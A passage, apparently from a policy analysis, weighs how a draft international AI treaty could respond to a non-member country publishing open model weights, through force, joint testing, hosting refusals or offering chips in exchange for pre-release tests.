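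For this reason the draft allows members to use force as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so members could treat training an ordinary commercial model as grounds for a cyberattack or an airstrike. Bombing the data centre after the weights were published would not destroy the copies. It might also leave inspectors knowing less than before, as happened in Iran.

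Joint tests would show other governments what the model could do, but would not stop the company from releasing it. If the company offered the model through its own service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, testers might have a week or two to warn software companies and hospitals. Members' hosting sites could refuse to list either version. Casual users might then give up on the large version, but the small one would soon be available elsewhere. None of the four designs would reach a copy running on someone's home computer.

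The other way to deal with the country is to get it to join. The most obvious inducement is the legal supply of chips in Belfield's agreement, since a company four months behind and short of chips would gain a great deal from it. In return, members could ask the country to allow tests of its models before publication and to withhold any that failed. The chips would help the country catch up, so the other members would have to decide whether limits on what it publishes are worth facing a stronger competitor.
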